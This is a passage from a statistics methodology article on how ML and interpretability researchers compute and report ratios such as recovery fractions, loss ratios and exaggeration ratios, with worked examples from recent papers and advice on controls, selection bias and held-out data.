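Some measurements change even when researchers keep the code, data and seed the same. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied experiments in which researchers edit a model's internal state and check whether the answer changes as expected. Such an edit can succeed for the wrong reason, by activating a part of the network that the model never uses on ordinary text. Liu and Chen planted such hidden pathways in four models, so they would know which successes depended on them, and tested several methods of detecting those successes.

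Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU. Among successful edits, one detection method's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score of their own method fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The number of successful edits that depended on a planted pathway fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

Those counts give rates of 24% and 7.7%, a ratio of 3.1. The usual formula for independent events gives an interval of 2.4 to 4.0, which would look like strong evidence of a real effect if the columns were two methods instead of two GPUs. The interval is much too narrow because the edits are not independent. Many of them use a direction that an optimiser finds in many small steps, and tiny rounding differences between GPUs can lead it to a different direction. All the edits that use this direction then change together. The unit of replication is therefore closer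 to the optimisation run than to the single edit, and each GPU had only one set of runs.

The hardware test is a single comparison on one small configuration, and its largest change was 0.21. When Liu and Chen scored the methods on identifying which of all the edits, successful or not, relied mainly on a planted pathway, their own method scored 1.00 on both GPUs, and no method's score changed by more than 0.05. Averages over many configurations were also fairly stable across the three seeds they used for the larger models. For the three types of pathway their method was designed to detect, it beat one of the standard methods by at least 0.26 with every seed, in every model and task, which is more than any change they saw between GPUs.

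## Recovery fractions: ratios whose denominator is a difference

A recovery fraction divides by the gap between two reference conditions, so its denominator is a difference between two measurements. The two main examples are faithfulness, in interpretability, and performance gap recovered, in AI safety research.

Faithfulness comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researchers run the model on a clean prompt, where it shows the behaviour of interest, and on a corrupted version of that prompt. They then rerun the corrupted prompt while overwriting the activity of chosen components with activity saved from the clean run. If $\ell$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer,

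$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the whole preference.

Performance gap recovered comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training data, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those imperfect labels. The researchers also train the strong model on correct answers, and call its score the strong ceiling. The fraction is

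$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

### Why a difference makes a worse denominator

Subtracting one noisy score from another adds their variances but leaves a smaller number to divide by. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports fractions for DeepSeek models on a mathematics test which imply that the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. The test has 500 questions, so the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, and the coefficients of variation (CVs) are 12% and 9%. The difference is 8.2 points with a standard error of 2.3 points, so its CV is 28%. Reducing that CV to 10% would take about 3,800 questions.

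The weak model's score also appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so an error in it shifts both. To see the effect, write $R$ for the true fraction and subtract $R$ times the denominator from the numerator. The result is

$$\text{student} - (1-R)\,\text{weak} - R\,\text{ceiling}$$

If the three scores have independent errors with variances $V_s$, $V_w$ and $V_c$, the delta method gives

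$$\text{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{V_s + (1-R)^2\,V_w + R^2\,V_c}{(\text{ceiling} - \text{weak})^2}$$

Noise in the weak score has little effect on the recovery fraction when the student recovers nearly the whole gap, and noise in the ceiling has little effect when the student recovers almost nothing. Noise in the student's score always has its full effect, however much of the gap the student recovers. A small gap magnifies all three effects.

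The shared score also changes the bias, which is approximately

$$\frac{R\,V_c - (1-R)\,V_w}{(\text{ceiling} - \text{weak})^2}$$

With the variances above, a student no better than its weak teacher would appear to recover −3% on average. The average is negative because a weak score that is too high by chance makes the numerator negative and the gap too small, which makes the fraction more negative, while a weak score that is too low makes the numerator positive but the gap too large, which brings the fraction closer to zero.

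### The interval around 66%

In Shi and colleagues' baseline experiment, the student scored 16.8%, recovering 5.4 of the 8.2 points between its weak teacher and the ceiling, or 66%. If each model had answered its own independent set of 500 questions, Fieller's interval (the set of fractions consistent with the data) would run from 16% to 138%. The student may have only slightly outperformed its teacher, or it may have exceeded the ceiling. Ignoring the fact that the numerator and denominator both subtract the teacher's score would raise the upper limit to 174%.

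In fact, Shi and colleagues gave all three models the same 500 questions. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so comparing them question by question cancels part of the random error. The published percentages are not enough to calculate how much. If the correlation between any two models' results on a question were 0.5, the interval would narrow to 32%–109%.

Training randomness widens the interval further. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned both the student and the ceiling, and they report one accuracy per condition. The weak model is a released chat model, so it adds no training noise. If the true accuracy of a fine-tuned model varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval would run from 6% to 187%, even with pairing. With a standard deviation of 3.9 points, it would have no upper limit. The three fine-tuning runs of the Greek reasoning model described earlier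 had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, though on a different test.

The same models' recovery fraction is much more precise on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where the gap is wider and there are more questions. Both intervals below treat the three scores as independent and exclude training noise.

| Test | Questions | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered | 95% Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
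| MATH | 500 | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 66% | 16% to 138% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% | 40% to 63% |

A reader who saw only the two fractions would have no reason to trust the second more than the first.

Shi and colleagues' improved method reached 127% on MATH, and the best of three settings for a further round of training reached 134%. A fraction can exceed 100% because the ceiling is just another trained model, which the student can outperform. But the student at 127% got just 11 more questions right than the ceiling model, and the fraction's interval runs from 72% to 255%, so this is weak evidence that the student was better. Accuracies are more useful for comparing the improved method with the baseline, because both methods' fractions divide by the same uncertain gap. The improved method was 5.0 points more accurate, with an interval of 0.1 to 9.9 that doesn't account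 for pairing, which could narrow it.

### Averaging fractions or dividing averages

Performance gap recovered usually has one denominator per test, but activation patching has one for each prompt, so researchers again have to choose between a mean of ratios and a ratio of means.

Suppose that corruption lowers a model's preference for the correct answer by 4 units on one prompt and by 0.1 on another. A patch restores 3.2 units on the first prompt but lowers the preference by a further 0.3 on the second. The recovery fractions are 80% and −300%, which average −110%. Dividing the average recovery by the average drop gives 1.45/2.05, or 71%. If the patch had instead raised the preference on the second prompt by 0.3, the average fraction would have been 190% and the ratio of averages 85%.

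The two methods differ only in how they weight the prompts. With numerators $N_i$, denominators $D_i$ and fractions $R_i = N_i/D_i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i N_i}{\sum_i D_i} = \sum_i \frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j}\,R_i$$

Dividing averages weights each prompt in proportion to its gap, so prompts on which the corruption had little effect hardly count. This makes the result much more stable, but it can hide the circuit's failure on a group of prompts with small gaps.

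Researchers disagree about whether to divide averages or average the ratios for individual prompts. A well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a short story recovers 87% of the full model's preference for that name, calculated as a ratio of averages. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that averaging the ratios would be more natural. That seems right for a claim that the circuit explains the model's answer on each prompt, since a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest could still score 100% on the ratio of averages. But Méloux and colleagues found that a component's effect varies a lot between prompts, so an average of ratios can depend mostly on the few prompts with the smallest denominators.

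Choosing prompts carefully can keep the denominators away from zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) studied how vision-language models read values from bar charts. It averaged unclipped fractions over 500 questions per condition and confirmed that no denominator was smaller than a millionth. That check would miss a denominator of 0.01, which is small enough to produce a fraction in the hundreds. The choice of questions gives better protection, because the study kept only those that the models answered correctly on both the original and the altered chart, with a different correct answer for each. When a model switches answers between the charts, the denominator, which is the difference between its preferences on the two charts, is nearly always positive.

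With these questions, the fractions were stable. In one model, patching the part of the image where a bar's height had changed restored 78% of the preference, while patching the unchanged part of the bar restored 33%. The interval for the difference between these percentages was 43 to 48 percentage points. The results apply only to charts that the models read correctly.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use a similar filter. They compare a model's normal run with one in which they push its internal activity towards or away from refusing requests, and calculate a fraction at each position in the response. Before averaging the fractions, they drop positions where both runs predict the same next word.

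### What clipping does to the average

Another way to control extreme fractions is to clip them, replacing every value below 0 with 0 and every value above 1 with 1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips the fraction for each prompt and then averages. The five circuits tested, each with 3 to 13 attention heads, scored from 0.959 to 0.972. Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values can come from interventions that put the model in a state it would never normally reach, so they may be poor evidence of how the model works.

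Clipping also biases the average. If the true recovery is zero and the measured fractions are normally distributed around it with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$, the unclipped average is near zero because positive and negative errors cancel. Clipping sets the negative fractions to zero and keeps the positive ones. This raises the average to about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.12$, so a patch with no effect would appear to recover 12% of the behaviour.

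| True recovery | Clipped average, SD 0.1 | SD 0.3 | SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Clipping pulls every result towards the middle, which raises the scores of poor circuits and lowers those of good ones. Two circuits with the same true recovery can get different scores if their results scatter by different amounts. Using more prompts does not remove this bias, because it only narrows the interval around the biased value. With 2,000 prompts, Asiaee's tighter intervals extend only about 0.005 either side of the average. They are valid for the clipped average but do not show how far it is from the unclipped one.

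A high clipped average limits how many prompts can have low recovery. If the average is 0.97, at most 6% of prompts had a recovery below one half. But it doesn't limit how low recovery was on those prompts. If 3% of prompts had a recovery of −5 and the rest had exactly 1, the clipped average would be 0.97 and the unclipped average 0.82. Clipping also hides overshooting, since a circuit that doubled the model's preference on every prompt would score 1.

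### A bounded score for single prompts

Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that the denominator of faithfulness can be close to zero and that the fraction can be far above 1 or below 0. They point to a bounded alternative that Wu and Barez, both lead authors on the survey, proposed earlier in *Query Circuits* (2025).

Wu and Barez wanted to find the circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question, so they could not steady the denominator by averaging over prompts. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the usual fraction swung widely as they enlarged the circuit. Their score measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, relative to the gap. In terms of the usual fraction $R$, it is

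$$\text{bounded score} = 1 - \min(|1 - R|,\ 1)$$

The score equals $R$ when $R$ is between 0 and 1, falls from 1 to 0 as $R$ rises from 1 to 2, and is 0 otherwise. Unlike clipping, it penalises a circuit whose $R$ exceeds 1.

Wu and Barez illustrate the difference with three marketing questions. They measure performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

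| Question | Full model | Full model, corrupted question | Circuit | Usual fraction | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

For the first question, the gap is only 0.12, so a modest overshoot gives a recovery of 215%. For the third, the circuit assigns more probability to the wrong options, while the full model assigns almost all of it to the right one, so a score of zero is fair.

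The second question is a problem for both measures. The full model did better on the corrupted question than on the original, so the denominator is negative and there was no loss for the circuit to recover. The usual fraction of 1.32 looks odd enough to make a reader check, but the bounded score of 0.68 looks like an ordinary, fairly good result. Anyone using the bounded score should therefore report how many denominators were negative or close to zero.

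Bounding also makes scores ambiguous. A score of 0.68 can mean a recovery of 68% or 132%, and a score of zero can mean no recovery, a large effect in the wrong direction or a large overshoot. When recovery is high, scatter also biases the average of bounded scores more than the average of clipped scores. With a true recovery of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is 0.76 after bounding and 0.88 after clipping.

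The score still seems useful for ranking circuits. Wu and Barez found ten circuits for each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias. Switching off gender-related features from the highest-scoring circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 on the model's internal scale, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring one. There is weaker evidence that the score can be read as a percentage of behaviour explained. Wu and Barez's headline figure, that 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on a question, is an average of bounded scores for the best of ten circuits per question.

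Sparse autoencoders raise the opposite problem, a denominator so large that almost any result looks good. Researchers often replace a model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and report what share it recovers of the performance lost when the activity is removed. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 with the reconstruction. If setting the activity to zero raises the loss to 8.0, the reconstruction recovers 96%. If replacing the activity with its average raises the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction recovers 90%. Both fractions are stable, but their size depends on how much the reference condition (zero or the average) damages the model.

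### Carrying interpretability tools between models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, report recovery fractions that range from about −150% to above 100%. They tested whether a tool built for one language model works in another. One of their tools is a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse even harmless requests when researchers add it. Another is a correctness direction, which ranks the possible answers to a question. To carry a tool across, they fitted a linear map from the first model's internal activity to the second's, using unlabelled prompts. They then calculated

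$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{effect with the carried tool} - \text{effect with no tool}}{\text{effect with the target's own tool} - \text{effect with no tool}}$$

The map worked far better for refusal than for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each figure below averages over many pairs of models, with the prompts resampled for each of the five seeds.

| Tool and extra prompts for the map | Mean recovery | Range of the five seed averages |
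|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% | 99% to 108% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 43% | 14% to 65% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | 84% to 95% |

A small denominator explains part of the contrast. The refusal direction typically raises refusals from about 2% to between 50% and 100%, while the correctness direction raises ARC accuracy by about 22 points on average. The range from 14% to 65% is therefore a difference of roughly 11 points of accuracy. But most of the spread with 10 questions must come from the map, because the spread nearly disappears with 200 questions and the same targets.

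The spread also shows that the pairs of models are not independent. Within a pair, recovery on ARC with 10 questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across seeds. If the 90 pairs varied independently, the averages for each seed would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the five averages would typically span about 7 points, but they spanned 51. An unlucky draw of questions evidently affects most pairs at once, so the five seeds provide closer to five measurements of this variation than 450. Armstrong and colleagues calculated their interval for the mean, 8% to 69%, by resampling models but not seeds.

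The large negative values come from the control experiments. When Armstrong and colleagues carried a random direction through the map, it recovered 0% of the refusal effect but −149% of the gain on ARC. Chance guessing, rather than severe instability, accounts for the −149%. With no tool, the models pick the answer they consider most probable and are right about 57% of the time, while with a random direction they should be right about 25% of the time. Putting 25% into the formula for each of the nine target models gives an average of about −160%, close to the measured value. For refusal, a random direction leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so the same control gives a fraction near zero.

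A recovery of zero on ARC therefore means that the transferred tool does no better than using no tool, though some information may still have carried across. A map fitted only to ordinary questions recovered 16% of the gain on ARC, but would have recovered about two thirds if the gain were measured from chance. The 16% figure is more useful for deciding whether to use the transferred tool, and the two-thirds figure for judging whether the two models represent correctness in a similar way.

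Armstrong and colleagues left out targets whose own tool had little effect. On ARC they required a gain of at least 5 points, which excluded two models. In one of these, the model's own correctness direction lowered accuracy from 37% to 34%, so the denominator would have been −3 points. A random direction that gave 25% accuracy would then have "recovered" 400% of the effect. Excluding such targets is reasonable, but the average then describes only models in which the tool already works.

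Even among the remaining targets, the same shortfall looks worse when the target's own effect is smaller. Six of the eight weakest refusal runs with 16 prompts of each kind had the same target, Llama-3.2-1B, whose own direction raises refusals by only about 50 points. A shortfall of 25 points reduces recovery to about 50% in that model, but only to 75% in a model with a 100-point effect. For a third tool, which detects whether a review is positive or negative, Armstrong and colleagues reported the difference in accuracy instead of the fraction, because some models' own detectors were too close to chance to give a stable denominator.

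## Unchanged-model controls and selective reporting

In an unchanged-model control, researchers run their full evaluation twice on the same unaltered model, treat the results as "before" and "after", and calculate the usual statistic. Any effect they find comes from the measurement itself. In these controls, a ratio of two small counts is often far from 1, the value that indicates no change.

### Nine losses and six gains

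Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used this control to study self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. Average accuracy can rise even if the model loses the ability to solve some problems, so researchers also count the individual problems that change:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\text{problems solved before training but not after}}{\text{problems solved after training but not before}}$$

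A ratio above 1 means that the model lost more problems than it gained through training. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with no training in between. They recorded one answer per problem and had the model always pick its most probable next word, which should make its answers repeatable. The model appeared to lose nine problems and gain six, a ratio of 1.5.

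Chance alone can easily produce an uneven ratio of gains to losses. If the model hasn't changed, a problem with different results in the two evaluations is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Fifteen coin tosses split 9–6 or more unevenly 61% of the time, so most unchanged models with 15 such problems would have a ratio of at least 1.5 or at most 0.67.

Xu and colleagues ran the same control on other problem sets and on a second model. The intervals below assume that the changed problems are independent.

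| Untrained model and problem set | Problems | Losses | Gains | Loss ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 200 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 60 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.07 to 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, borderline problems | 1,163 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 60 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.7 |

A poor measurement can still give a ratio near 1 in the control. On the borderline problems, which the model solves about half the time, 19% of the results changed without any training. These false changes add about equally to the counts of losses and gains, which pulls a real ratio towards 1. If training made a model lose 20 problems and gain 5, the true ratio would be 4, but 15 false losses and 15 false gains would reduce the measured ratio to 35/20, or 1.75. Papers should therefore report the control's two counts as well as their ratio.

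### The batching experiment

Servers often process several requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch can slightly change how the calculations round. A rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer then differs too. The untrained model answered one geometry problem twice. Its answers were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one ended with the correct 180 degrees and the other with 120.

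To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues ran the 200 problems twice with 64 requests at once and twice with one request at a time. Results changed between runs on 16 problems with batching and on 4 without it. Batching seems to cause about three quarters of the false changes. Because so few results changed, the log interval for that share is wide, from about a quarter to nine tenths. The remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same server, which the researchers could not control.

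Sending requests one at a time does not fix this, so Xu and colleagues collected 128 answers per problem and measured the share that were correct, or the solve rate. They counted a loss only if the solve rate ended below 41%, and a gain only if it ended at 59% or above. On the original 200 problems, the untrained model then had one loss and no gains, which makes the loss ratio infinite even though the measurement is much better. The solve rates also show how misleading single answers were. One supposedly lost problem had a solve rate of 90% both times, and one supposedly gained problem had fallen from 13% to 2%.

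### A correction checked only once

Another statistic is meant to show whether training gives a model new abilities. Researchers take the problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts and calculate the share that the trained model solves at least once. Xu and colleagues calculated this share on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, for a model that had received no such training. The model failed 25 problems in every attempt of one evaluation but solved 7 of them (28%) in the next.

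The rate is well above zero because a model can fail 128 times on a problem it can sometimes solve. If its true solve rate is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128.

All seven problems had exactly one success, so requiring two successes seemed an obvious correction. It reduced the untrained model's rate from 7 in 25 to 0 in 25. But Xu and colleagues had measured this null (the value of the statistic when nothing has changed) only once, and zero events in 25 cases rule out only rates above about 12%.

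Every experiment had begun by evaluating the same untrained model, so checking the null required no new runs. These 11 evaluations formed 110 ordered before-and-after pairs, in which the corrected rate averaged 5.8% (interval 3.8% to 7.8%). One self-training method had a corrected rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8%. That is slightly below the untrained model's average, but compared with a null of zero it would have looked like a small new ability.

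A few more evaluations would not have been enough to estimate the null reliably. Estimates from four of the 11 evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. Every possible selection came within two percentage points of the full estimate only once it included nine evaluations. Calculating the null from the solve rates instead of measuring it gave 4.4%, which is also too low.

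Xu and colleagues finally replaced the threshold with a statistical test. For each problem, they compared the trained model's successes in 128 attempts with the untrained model's successes in all 1,408 of its attempts, and corrected for the number of problems tested. As a control, they repeated the test with each of the 11 untrained evaluations in place of the trained model's, and found no improvements.

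### Which findings survived

The clearest surviving result concerns 22 AIME problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation, which trains the model on a stronger model's answers, improved results on 8 to 11 of them, depending on the seed. The self-training methods improved results on 0 to 2. Xu and colleagues could not show that distillation does better on problems the original model never solved. There were only ten of those, and distillation improved results on five with at least one seed, compared with two for self-training.

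Self-training also caused real losses. Of the 1,163 borderline problems, the model lost 106 after training with STaR, which uses the model's own correct answers, while average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. It lost 88 after training on its most common answers. An untrained model evaluated twice lost 5, but the trained models had four evaluations each, and a control with four typically lost 8. Matching the number of evaluations reduces the ratio of trained to control losses from about 18–21 to 11–13. More than half of the losses involved a larger drop in solve rate than any change in the untrained model. Because the problems were selected for being borderline, these counts do not show how much a model would forget on ordinary problems.

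The result of the comparison between the two self-training methods did not replicate when Xu and colleagues retrained with new seeds and scored every model on the same 175 problems.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, losses/gains | 19/27 = 0.70 | 17/23 = 0.74 | 10/22 = 0.45 |
| Most common answer, losses/gains | 11/20 = 0.55 | 29/19 = 1.53 | 24/18 = 1.33 |

With seed 0, training on the most common answer looks like the safer method, but with the other two seeds it loses more problems than it gains. Resampling the problems for seed 0 on the full set gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, which excludes both later results. Some of the spread between seeds may still be luck on individual problems. If each changed problem were independently gained or lost with the same odds for all three seeds, ratios this different would occur about 8% of the time.

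An apparent safety effect also disappeared on retesting. On a test with ten prompts, STaR appeared to make the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues then tested the same trained model three times with 50 prompts and found drops of 5, 1 and 0.5 points. For the other self-training method, the drops were 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was significant. A study that had run only that test could have reported a loss of safety. The data also don't show that self-training is safe, because they rule out only changes larger than about 11 points.

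### What an unchanged model cannot reveal

Some errors appear only after training, so an unchanged-model control cannot detect them. Distillation had a loss ratio of 1.10 on the borderline problems, the worst of the three methods. But the distilled model had learned to write longer answers, and after one round of training 65% of them hit the length limit, up from 17%. Answers cut off at the limit counted as wrong. Among completed answers, accuracy rose from 66% to 85%, though this probably overstates the improvement because easy problems need shorter answers. Xu and colleagues found the error by recording how many answers were cut off.

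An unchanged model contains no new training noise, so researchers who want to include that noise have to repeat the same training with a new seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use such a repeat as their control condition because it gives "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". An unchanged model is the right control for a claim that one particular model has changed, but a claim that one training method is better than another needs the repeated training.

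The noise can be large even in a ratio of averages. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) tests methods of rewriting a software tool's documentation by measuring how many calls an AI agent needs to use the tool correctly. The ratio between two evaluations with identical documentation had a 95% range of 0.64 to 1.56, and about one comparison in eight crossed a conventional threshold for an improvement. Huang also warns against estimating this noise only from tools whose documentation a method left unchanged, because those tools are not a representative sample and make the results look less noisy.

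### Inflation by selection

If researchers report only significant or striking results, published ratios are too large on average, even when the measurements are sound. This inflation adds to the small-sample bias, which affects ratios even without selective reporting.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure it with the exaggeration ratio:

$$\text{exaggeration ratio} = \frac{\text{average size of the significant estimates}}{\text{size of the true effect}}$$

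Reporting only significant results exaggerates effects more when a study has low power, meaning a low chance of finding a significant effect. At 80% power, significant estimates are on average only 1.12 times the true effect, but the exaggeration grows quickly below 50% power. For ratios, the exaggeration is best calculated on the log ratio.

Suppose a treatment has a true ratio of 1.5 and the coefficient of variation across runs is 28%. If each group has three runs and the observed spread matches the true spread, the earlier formula for interval width implies that only ratios above about 1.89 are significant. Every significant result therefore overstates the true ratio by at least a quarter.

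| Runs per group | Smallest significant ratio | Chance of significance | Typical significant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.89 | 16% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 49% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 87% | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 99% | 1.50 |

With three runs, a true increase of 50% would typically be published as an increase of more than 100%. But the observed spread also varies, and some studies reach significance because their runs happen to lie close together. Allowing for this, 28% of three-run studies would be significant, and their typical increase would be 80%.

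Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The ratio of 1.17 was statistically significant. But known influences on the sex of babies are small, so the true difference was very unlikely to exceed one percentage point. If the true difference was one point, a significant result from this survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

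Later work suggests that severe exaggeration is common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of clinical trials at 13%, and at that power significant estimates are about 2.9 times too large. Exaggeration by that factor on the log scale turns a true ratio of 1.2 into 1.7. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same pattern in comparisons of language-processing models, with greater exaggeration when test sets are smaller or the models are closer in accuracy.

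Confidence intervals do not fully protect against selective reporting. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, intervals around significant estimates contain the true value less often than they should. At 13% power, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value in about 79% of significant results.

The exaggeration ratio's main weakness is that calculating it requires the true effect, which nobody knows. Using the study's own estimate instead is circular, because an estimate that is too large by chance also makes the study's statistical power look high. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend using a range of plausible effects from other research, but a new kind of experiment may have none to draw on. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman now sees these calculations as having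 mainly rhetorical value and would not use them in practice, although he and Carlin recommended them much more strongly in 2014. The calculations still seem useful for deciding how many runs a study needs.

A different correction needs only the selection rule. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) asks which true effect would make the observed estimate the median of all estimates that pass the threshold. With the log ratio $x$ and the threshold $c$ both measured in standard errors, the corrected value $\mu$ solves

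$$\frac{\Phi(x-\mu)-\Phi(c-\mu)}{1-\Phi(c-\mu)} = 0.5$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In the three-run example, with the spread taken as known, a reported ratio of 3.0 stays almost the same, 2.5 becomes 2.4, and 2.0 becomes 1.1. A result that only just passed the threshold is therefore weak evidence of any effect.

### Choosing the best layer, feature or strength

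Selection also happens within a single study. An interpretability researcher may try an intervention in every layer of a model, or ablate hundreds of features, and report the largest effect. Researchers who steer a model, by adding a pattern to its internal activity, usually try several strengths and keep the best. If they measure the chosen intervention's effect on the same data they used to choose it, the estimate is too high, because an intervention is more likely to be chosen when random error inflates its measured effect.

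If no candidate had any effect and each ratio were as noisy as in the three-run example, the largest of 10 independent ratios would typically be about 1.4, the largest of 32 about 1.6 and the largest of 1,000 about 2.1. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which makes the inflation smaller.

Ranking candidates by a ratio also favours those with an unusually low baseline. If 100 features all had a true ratio of 5 and were each measured as noisily as in the invented experiment, two or three would by chance have a measured baseline at least two standard errors too low. That error is enough to raise the measured ratio above 12.

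When a candidate is selected for having the largest estimated effect, the ordinary interval around that estimate can miss the true value almost every time. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulated this selection among candidates with no real effects. The usual 90% interval for the selected candidate contained the true value in only 0.85% of the simulated data sets. Coverage rose to 78% with medium effects and 89% with strong ones, because a candidate that is clearly the best is chosen regardless of luck.

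The Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval to allow for the number of candidate layers, helps only partly. In a simulation in which only one layer had a real effect, the corrected 90% intervals had 98% coverage overall, but only 81% when the selected layer had no effect.

A search through enough components can find significant correlations even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats this with a language model whose weights are random. Among many combinations of layer and activity pattern, some correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations. However,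 a simple classifier trained on the random network's activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not change that. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with a randomised network as well as with chance.

### Held-out data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, feature or strength on one part of the data and measure its effect on another. Neufeld and colleagues call this sample splitting. The errors that favored the chosen option are absent from the new data, so the usual formulas for confidence intervals work again. The researcher can even choose informally, for example by looking at a graph, as long as they have not seen the held-out part.

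Splitting leaves less data for choosing, which makes a poor choice more likely, and less for measuring, which widens the interval. Prompts are usually easy enough to collect that splitting them is practical. With five training runs, any split leaves at most four for the measurement, so it is better to choose with the existing runs and then train new ones to measure.

The held-out part must also match the claim. New prompts are enough for a claim about one model, but a claim about a training method needs new training runs. In the soft-prompting study described earlier, the researchers chose the prompt lengths using one seed, and runs with two new seeds scored much lower.

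Sometimes there is nothing to split, because each candidate has only one measured value. If the errors are normal with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, data thinning can divide that value $Y$ into two independent parts:

$$Y_{\text{choose}} = \varepsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\text{measure}} = Y - Y_{\text{choose}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the information used for choosing, and $\zeta$ is random noise with variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. Dividing $Y_{\text{measure}}$ by $1-\varepsilon$ gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's effect. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares such methods for studies that report only significant results. When the true effect is close to zero, the ordinary estimate is extremely biased, and the methods that add noise before selecting have the smallest errors. But with three runs per candidate, the estimate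 of $\sigma$ is very uncertain, so new runs are safer.

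## How to measure and report a ratio

Many problems with ratios are easier to prevent before an experiment than to correct afterwards. The procedure below lists the decisions in order, from defining the ratio to reporting the raw values, and applies each to the invented experiment.

### Name the quantity and the unit of replication

The phrase "five times as often" doesn't specify which average the researchers used or which models the claim covers. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, recommends settling such questions before collecting data. In the invented experiment, the ratio would be fully defined as the average misbehaviour rate of models trained on the suspect data, divided by the average rate of models trained on ordinary data, where models within a group differ only in their seeds. This definition uses the ratio of means, with the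 training run as the unit of replication, and limits the claim to one architecture and one pair of data sets. Trott points out that interpretability researchers find it hard to say how far a result generalises, because nobody has defined a representative sample of language models.

Some claims generalize over two kinds of unit. If researchers measure a feature's effect with three dictionaries on 1,000 prompts each, and claim that the effect would hold for new dictionaries as well as new prompts, having only three dictionaries limits the precision of the estimate.

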